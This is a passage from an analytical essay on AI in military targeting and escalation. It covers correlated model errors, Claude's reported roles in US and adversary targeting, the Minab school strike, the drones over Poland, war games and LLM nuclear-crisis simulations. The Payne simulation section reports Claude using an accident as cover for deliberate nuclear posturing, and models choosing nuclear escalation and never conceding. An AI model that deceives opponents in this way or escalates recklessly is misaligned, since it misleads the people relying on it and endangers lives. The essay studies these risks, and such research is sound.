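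Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used measures closer to *r*. They started from *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If the models are equally accurate, error consistency equals *r*. The chance rate is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), and correlation adds 2*r* × *p*(1 − *p*) to it, which is a fraction *r* of the most it could add. They then refined the measure to count two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and to take account of how confident the models are.

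They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group, so that one company's copies of its own model would not distort the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The pattern held within individual subjects, and harder questions accounted for little of it. It also seemed to persist in models with a different type of network design.

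If targeting programs follow the same pattern, better software on both sides could produce more false alarms on both sides at once. In an invented example, each program halves its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The chance that at least one side has a false alarm falls from 1.8 to 0.7 per cent, but the chance that both do rises from 0.21 to 0.30 per cent. A small enough rise in correlation would leave both chances lower.

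Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of using a second program to check the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a model from Meta's Llama family 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41. Adding more programs may not help much. When Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to choose the best quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had instead chosen its applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because models can correctly agree that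 an applicant is unsuitable.

There is less evidence on image recognition, which matters more for targeting. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised a measure called error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. They found that classifiers of different designs made very similar errors, but that the overlap with people's errors was little above chance. This supports having a person check the image, since the person is more likely to make different mistakes. That advantage may be shrinking, because Goel and colleagues mention later work by Geirhos's group in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. The advantage also disappears if the person simply accepts the machine's answer, as participants in experiments on automation bias often do.

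None of these experiments used military software. The language models often got their exam questions wrong, whereas a useful alarm has to be right nearly all the time, and rare errors could be more or less correlated than frequent ones. The experiments are good evidence that programs from different makers do not make mistakes independently, but they cannot provide a value of *r* for two armies.

### The same model on opposing sides

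In 2026 people on both sides of the conflict between the United States and Iran used Claude in targeting work. Accounts differ on its role in the American system. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven, running with Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The officials know the system best, but they have a reason to play down Claude's part.

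Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an Iran-linked user had Claude help build a program that compiled handbooks on American naval forces in the region. The material included the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for finding commercial satellite images, a list of websites that revealed ship movements, and names of American personnel taken from photo captions. Anthropic did not say whether anyone used the handbooks in an attack. Its account comes from its own records, which outsiders can't check.

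The same model therefore contributed to the *find* step for both sides, but in different ways. For the Iranian user, it mostly wrote software and organised public information. An error in a handbook, such as the wrong identifier for a destroyer, would not appear in Maven, and the US Navy already knows its own ships' locations.

Shared errors would matter more if both sides used the same model to interpret each other's movements. If that model tended to describe routine mobilisation as preparation for an attack, and both governments relied on its summaries, each could come to believe that the other was about to strike, even though they had not misidentified the same object. The published accounts do not show that either side used Claude this way.

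A similar overlap exists between the United States and China. Anthropic reported that a China-based user, whom it linked to research institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, had Claude build about 16 software modules for attacking air defences. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability. During the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including an early-warning radar and Patriot batteries. The United States has since moved to replace Claude in its own systems, so this overlap may not last. But several armies could still choose from the same few leading models, and Kim and colleagues found that different models still make some of the same errors.

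### Training on the enemy's footage

Anthropic also described a small team in Russia using Claude to build a swarm of attack drones. The team trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage gathered online and sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian equipment listed as friendly. It designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. It loaded low-level software onto circuit boards and tested the system in simulation. Anthropic thinks the developers were freelancers, not a state body. They claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic could not confirm this. There is no public evidence that the drones reached the front.

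This is the clearest known case of one side's developers learning from the other side's pictures. The resulting program may not make the same mistakes as Ukrainian software, though, because Ukrainian developers can train on the army's own footage, while outsiders can get only what units publish. Published clips tend to show successful strikes, with the vehicle centered and well lit. A classifier trained mainly on them would probably do badly on half-hidden vehicles, which are also hard for Ukrainian programs, but it would have other weaknesses that those programs don't.

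The two sides also label the same vehicles differently, because one side's friendly tank is the other's target. Ukrainian drones mostly film Russian vehicles, so their footage is likely to give the Russian team many examples of friendly vehicles and fewer of the Ukrainian equipment it wanted to find. If the Russian classifier confused the two armies' similar tanks, it might spare a Ukrainian tank or attack a Russian one. Neither mistake would produce the double alarm in the formula. A double alarm is more likely if both sides' programs mistake a civilian van for a military vehicle, because each side could treat it as the enemy's.

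### The school in Minab

The best-documented targeting error of the Iran war came from a record that only one side held. On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the bombing, American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

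The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The Washington Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, that it had its own entrances by early 2016, and that a play area was visible by 2017. The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an office responsible for updating it. In 2019 an analyst noted the changes at Minab in a tool with no link to that database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory.

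Early accounts of the Iran school strike mostly cleared AI. Two people told Reuters (2026) in March that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models were to blame and thought it unlikely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials blamed the people who had compiled the target lists, and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The military also had software for comparing old and new satellite images, but reviewers normally used it only after noticing something odd. Nobody has said publicly whether they used it in this case.

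In September Bloomberg, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, gave AI a larger part in the strike than earlier accounts had. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which retells Bloomberg's report, the inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes, citing the same report, adds that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, that some American staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg had not reported otherwise. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry's findings by late October.

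In all these accounts, the record was wrong before any software used it. The accounts differ on whether Maven made people less likely to notice. The later one comes from people closer to the inquiry, but they were anonymous. Staff had missed the error in several earlier reviews, so a slower process using the same database might well have missed it too. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received a fresh check because the campaign moved so fast. It seems most likely that old data caused the error and that speed and trust in the software removed some of the remaining chances to catch it.

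Iran could not have made the same mistake, because its own authorities knew the building was a school. The error also happened in a war that had already begun, so it doesn't show whether such an error could start one. A check by Israel, an American ally, might have failed too. Five people told the Post that Israel also uses Maven and that many of the locations on the target lists came from Israeli intelligence. Israeli officials said the two countries had not cross-checked this target. A cross-check would have helped only if Israel's records differed from the American ones.

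### Whether similar estimates could prevent wars

Another argument is that opponents whose systems reach similar conclusions should fight less. It draws on the American political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which predates such software by decades. Fearon reasoned that because war is costly, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason governments miss it is that they disagree about who would win.

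Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 60 from war (70 minus the cost) and will not accept less in a deal. Country B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent, so it expects 50 from war (60 minus the cost) and will not give A more than 50. No deal satisfies both. If both countries' software instead put A's chance at 55 per cent, A would accept anything above 45 and B would give up anything below 65, so they could settle. In general, a deal is possible if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined costs of war. In the first case the gap is 30 and the combined costs are 20.

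The shared estimate can prevent war even if it is inaccurate. If A's true chance of winning is 70 per cent and both sides' software estimates it at 55 per cent, A gets less than it could have demanded, but both avoid the war. Errors that two governments share may therefore be safer in bargaining than errors only one of them makes.

But Fearon thought governments disagree mainly because they have private information, not because they calculate differently. Each knows things the other doesn't, such as whether it has a secret weapon or how willing it is to suffer losses, and has a reason to lie about them to get a better deal. Similar software doesn't remove that disagreement if each side enters different secrets. Even if the estimates matched, each government would have to know that they did, and a government that wants concessions has good reason to claim that its software predicts an easy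 victory.

Fearon also identified a kind of war that can happen even when both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose both agree that A would win 65 per cent of the time if it struck first and 35 per cent if B did, and war again costs each side 10. A expects 55 from striking first. B also expects 55 from striking first, so it will not give A more than 45. No settlement is therefore better for both sides than a surprise attack, although they agree on every number. Each would need the other to promise not to attack, and neither could rely on that promise. This is the first-strike problem that Schelling described, and similar software could make it worse by showing both governments the same advantage in moving first. The argument that similar software has a calming effect is therefore strongest in slow disputes over who is stronger, and weakest in crises where forces are easy to find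 and destroy.

### What nobody has measured

No public source gives a value of *r* for any two opposing armies. Armies keep their training data secret, so outsiders don't know how much the two sides' data overlap. Outsiders also don't know how often two governments' programs examine the same events.

Two programs whose errors are independent on a fixed set of images could still raise false alarms together in a crisis, because one side's reaction to a false alarm becomes input to the other side's program. If side A's program falsely detects an attack and A scatters its launchers, side B's program may correctly detect the movement but misclassify it as preparation for a strike. To measure this effect, researchers would have to run the two systems against each other as well as compare their answers on the same images.

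The simpler measurement would not be hard for a government that has captured enemy software. If Ukrainian investigators recovered enough of the recognition program from the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, they could test it and a Ukrainian program on the same 10,000 pictures of harmless objects. If each program raised about 100 false alarms, about one picture would set off both programs if their errors were independent, and about 50 would if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The pictures would have to resemble what the programs would see in a crisis, and nobody has such pictures for two countries that have not yet fought each other.

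## Can either side tell what the other's automated systems mean?

Even if both armies' software recognised every object correctly, each government would still have to work out why the other's machines had acted. Suppose a drone crosses a border at night and hits a fuel depot beside a radar station. A leader may have ordered the strike. A commander or a program with authority to choose targets in the area may have chosen the depot. Or the drone may have malfunctioned. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a case of delegation, if Ukrainian investigators are right that people chose the place and the drone chose the target. Wreckage can reveal some of this, but investigators need weeks to examine it, and the victim's leaders may want to respond by morning.

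### How much one incident proves

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much an incident should change a government's estimate of whether the other side is hostile. The new odds of hostile intent are the odds the government assumed beforehand, multiplied by how many times more likely the incident would be if the other side were hostile than if it were not.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that its neighbour is preparing to attack. A neighbour preparing to attack would send a drone across the border 20 per cent of the time, perhaps to test the air defences, while one with no such plan would do so by mistake 0.2 per cent of the time. A drone crossing is therefore 100 times more likely if the neighbour is preparing to attack. After seeing one, the government should raise its odds to 100 to 9, which means being about 92 per cent sure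 that an attack is being prepared.

If the neighbour switches to cheap drones that navigate and pick targets by themselves, and mistakes become ten times as common, at 2 per cent, the odds fall to 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 such crises, in 100 of which the neighbour is hostile.

| Chance of an unintended incident | Hostile neighbour, incident occurs | Harmless neighbour, incident occurs | Chance that an incident means hostility |
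|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 crises | About 2 crises | 92% |
| 2% | 20 crises | 18 crises | 53% |

When 18 false warnings look just like 20 real ones, a warning has a 53 per cent chance of being real. That gives a leader who wants to wait a day a good reason to do so, but it also makes the real warnings much less credible.

Whether that much doubt would prevent a strike depends on how dangerous it is to wait. In the earlier calculation based on Schelling, when neither side had AI targeting, a government struck first if it put the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. When both sides had it, the threshold fell to 25 per cent. If leaders treat hostile intent as a coming attack, 53 per cent is below the first threshold and far above the second. The extra doubt would therefore restrain governments whose forces are hard to find, but do little to restrain those that fear losing their forces.

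A hostile government can also exploit the doubt. If it expects people to excuse a stray drone, it may send one 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, to map the radars that switch on. The victim should then be about 69 per cent sure of hostility, so heavy use makes the excuse somewhat less believable. Two independent incursions by error-prone drones should make the victim 92 per cent sure, as one incursion used to. But if one software fault sends 20 drones the same way, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

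The victim also needs to know the other army's error rate, which is secret. If mistakes have become ten times as common and the victim hasn't noticed, it will be 92 per cent sure that a strike was deliberate when it should be 53 per cent sure. Such an unnoticed rise in errors is most likely soon after an army fields a new system, which is also when Geist and Lohn's workshop participants expected the most misunderstandings. An army that has claimed its drones almost never make mistakes is also less likely to be believed when it says a strike was an accident.

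A calculation with only two cases doesn't fully capture delegation. If a program struck within the limits its commanders had set, their government can truthfully deny ordering the strike, but the victim may still hold that government responsible for letting software choose targets next to a border.

### Twenty drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied forces shot down several of them, the first known shots fired by a NATO member during the war, according to Daily Sabah's *Poland's Tusk rejects Trump's accidental drone strikes claims*. The number of drones is uncertain. Polish officials put it at 21 two days later, while Murdoch (2026), in *Polish SIM cards found inside Russian drones in Poland*, cites a Polish radio station's report of more than 30.

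Governments immediately disagreed about what the incursion meant. Donald Trump said it "could have been a mistake". Belarus's account fitted this. It said its forces had shot down some stray drones before they reached Poland and had exchanged information with their Polish and Lithuanian counterparts. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, replied that Poland knew it was not a mistake. The Polish, Lithuanian and Ukrainian foreign ministers called it a "deliberate and coordinated strike" in a joint statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, thought the Kremlin had wanted to test NATO's readiness.

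Sikorski also pointed out that on the night when 19 drones entered Poland, Russia had sent 400 drones and 40 missiles into Ukraine. The attack as a whole was clearly deliberate, but the incursion may not have been, because only about one drone entered Poland for every 21 sent into Ukraine, and jamming could push that many off course together. The reported destination of one drone is better evidence of intent. According to Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake* (2025), the German news agency dpa reported that at least one drone was heading for the airport at Rzeszów, the hub for military aid to Ukraine, and that officials citing NATO sources therefore considered an accident unlikely. Few drones would end up on that route by accident, but the claim rests on unnamed officials.

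Two allies can reach different conclusions from the same facts if they start with different expectations. Suppose both think such an incursion is ten times as likely if Russia meant it. A government that had put the chance of a deliberate probe at 50 per cent would become 91 per cent sure, while one that had put it at 10 per cent would become 53 per cent sure. Poland had more reason than the United States to expect the worst. Trump may also have had political reasons to prefer to see the incursion as an accident, and Poland had reasons to want allied help.

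NATO's response made sense whether the incursion was an accident or a deliberate probe. Mark Rutte, its secretary general, called the incursion reckless whatever Russia had intended, and within days the alliance began a new mission to strengthen air defences along its eastern side, which are useful in either case. A missile strike on the launch site would have been justified only if the incursion was deliberate.

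More than a year later the public still had no official answer. h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Lublin closed the case in October 2026 because they could not identify a culprit. Most of the file, including their reasoning, is secret. They were looking for a responsible person, so failing to find one does not mean that Russia sent the drones by accident. Investigators did find Polish SIM cards in some of the drones. If such cards turned up in half of deliberate incursions and a tenth of accidental ones, finding them would raise a 53 per cent suspicion that the incursion was deliberate to about 85 per cent. Those rates are guesses, and Russia could have fitted the cards for use in Ukraine, where a Polish card can roam.

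There is no public evidence that AI chose where these drones went. The case is still useful because the two sides would have more to argue about if software had picked the route or target.

### How people reacted in war games

Officials rarely work out such odds, and war games give some idea of what they do instead. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. For example, a captain may see an enemy ship turn away and take it as an attempt to reduce tension, while a program trained to recognise threats may record only a change of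 course.

An enemy can see a fleet move closer, but it cannot see how much autonomy the fleet's software has been given, so it has to take the other side's word or find out when the shooting starts. If it believes the announcement, the threat is convincing because the owner has given up some control, but that loss of control also means a fault could start a battle. RAND called the study exploratory, and a game's designers decide how quickly its machines react. The result therefore shows that this kind of escalation is possible, but is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

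Other experiments test how people respond when their side loses a machine instead of a crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with people aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. To test whether the crew made the difference, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games for *Wargame of Drones* with 28 players who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a plane whose four crew members had died.

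None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a tougher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even if the pilot survived.

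The players had no reason to doubt that Katunia had fired on purpose. They held back because they had lost so little, which would add to any restraint caused by doubt about intent. But this result applies to a government that has had a drone shot down, which is in a different position from one whose citizens a drone has killed. All the players were also on the American side, and Katunia never responded to their plans.

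Restraint of this kind may invite more incidents. In another of his games, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. His later book argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. This gives leaders more ways to act short of war, but the other side also has to guess what they mean more often.

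*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which an AI weapon misfires. In the game, 48 teams totaling 214 national security experts advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. The president could use a new AI weapon to protect an aircraft carrier from a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using the weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used it regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate or to keep things as they were.

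China's attitude changed what the teams chose. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, although with about 12 teams for each combination, the game could have missed a modest one. Under Bayes' rule, a weapon's error rate matters as much as prior suspicion in judging whether an attack was an accident. People who overlook the reliability of their own weapon will probably not think harder about the enemy's. The teams knew that the misfire was an accident, but the game did not test whether they could have convinced Beijing.

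Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on that experiment, also helped run a larger series of games, with 580 players in 115 games, about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Many players on teams that learned the enemy could probably cut off their ability to launch said this made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons. But some teams protected themselves by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems, and one planned to tell the enemy it had done so. After such an announcement, the enemy could not assume that a launch was the president's decision, and it would have more reason to fear an accident. These games were about hacking, so they are only an analogy for AI targeting. In the CSIS games, which did involve AI, players who knew a rival's AI capabilities chose similar strategies to players who did not.

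### Language models playing both sides

Researchers can use language models to simulate a crisis many times and can build accidents into the rules. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew this was an accident.

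Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the models could not tell an opponent's accidents from its deliberate moves. They also used their own accidents as cover. In one game Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", since the opponent might think both were planned. Human leaders could also use a real drone fault as cover for a deliberate move.

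All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. In one accident, GPT-5.2, which had mostly held back for 18 turns, chose nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited, and the accident rule turned them into an all-out attack. The opponent had relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint and could not have known from what it saw that the final attack was partly an accident.

The models were aggressive even without accidents. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 and GPT-5.2 in 64. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats or strikes. Deadlines had a large effect, with GPT-5.2 winning none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a time limit. But every game ended with a declared winner, which probably rewarded boldness, and 21 games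 are too few to estimate how often this would happen with other models or rules.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of running a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

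The inconsistency of the models' answers matters more for reading an opponent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent (42 per cent for DeepSeek), the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a government followed such advice, its opponent might mistake random variation for a change of policy. Models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and they had no human answers for comparison.

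Instructions can make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used an earlier simulation in which eight countries interact for 14 days, with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing all of them. They ran each version ten times. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and nuclear strikes fell from about six across the ten runs to none. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28 per cent, and turning down the randomness of its output reduced it by 48 per cent. Giving it a summary of research on escalation barely helped.

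Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. I wouldn't go that far based on one small model, and the score still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly.

The instruction was also fewer than 50 words long, and a government that wanted to look resolute could simply delete it.

These simulations bear only indirectly on AI target identification. A detection program labels objects and does not decide whether to go to war. The simulated models act as heads of state on the basis of short written briefings, without sensors, flight times or officers. The models are also poor stand-ins for people. When Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to three GPT models, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, but GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths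 did not significantly change the models' choices. The simulations are most relevant where language models already help to rank targets or summarise intelligence, as Claude did in Maven.

### Declarations, treaties and the problem of checking

The broadest commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed to test their systems, train operators to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures should make faults rarer. But the declaration is not binding, and neither Russia nor China had endorsed it by then, so it mostly covers countries that are unlikely to fight each other.

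The UN talks on autonomous weapons include Russia and China but had produced no binding rules by late 2026. Even a strong treaty would do little to help the side hit by a drone strike tell whether a person or a program chose the target, because the crater looks the same either way. The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets, so a treaty would probably not cover software that only recommends targets.

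The main obstacle to limiting the software itself is verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which two countries sign an arms control agreement while each relies on its own AI model in making decisions. No current method can establish that an advanced model will not make catastrophically escalatory choices, so neither country could trust the other's model. Elbaum and Panter found that 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation score, so an inspector would have to know which instructions the model will receive during a war.

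### An incidents agreement for machines

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been harassing each other for years, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required crews to keep clear of the other side's ships, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them, and to signal their manoeuvres. The two navies also promised to exchange information about collisions and to meet every year to review what had happened. Captains could see where the other side's guns were pointing, so neither navy had to inspect the other's ships to check compliance.

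Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It could set minimum distances between armed drones and the other side's ships, and require governments to give notice of tests and report faults quickly. Radar can check those distances whatever software is flying the drone. According to Breaking Defense, the Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tested safety rules for uncrewed craft in a tabletop game. The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused them, or agreed and then broke them. They thought the rules would still prevent some accidents, but this was one group in one game.

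An agreement would also make incidents rarer but each one more alarming. If it cut the chance of an unintended incursion from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the victim should be about 82 per cent sure that an incursion was hostile, rather than 53 per cent. The duty to report faults therefore matters as much as the duty to prevent them. Suppose an honest government phones within the hour after 80 per cent of its faults, and a hostile one phones to falsely claim a fault after 30 per cent of its attacks. Starting from 53 per cent, a call would lower the victim's suspicion to about 29 per cent, and silence would raise it to about 80 per cent.

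A call blaming an incident on a fault is useful only because lying governments make such calls less often than honest ones. If false calls carry no penalty, hostile governments will make them just as often, and the victim will learn nothing from a call. Regular meetings at which officers have to explain past incidents could make lying riskier, since a government that claims a fault every month would lose credibility.

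Recordings can help settle a dispute. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. Two days later the United States released the drone's video, which showed the jet's close passes and the damaged propeller. American officers were sure the harassment was deliberate but unsure whether the collision was.

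Governments could do something similar with the "glass boxes" that Altmann and Sauer suggested for storing a weapon's data. Each day, an army could give the other side a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The other side could then check that nobody had edited a log the army later released. This would not prove that the log was accurate in the first place, and the army would have to reveal how its software works when it most wants to hide it. In the Polish case, prosecutors kept even their reasons for closing the investigation secret.
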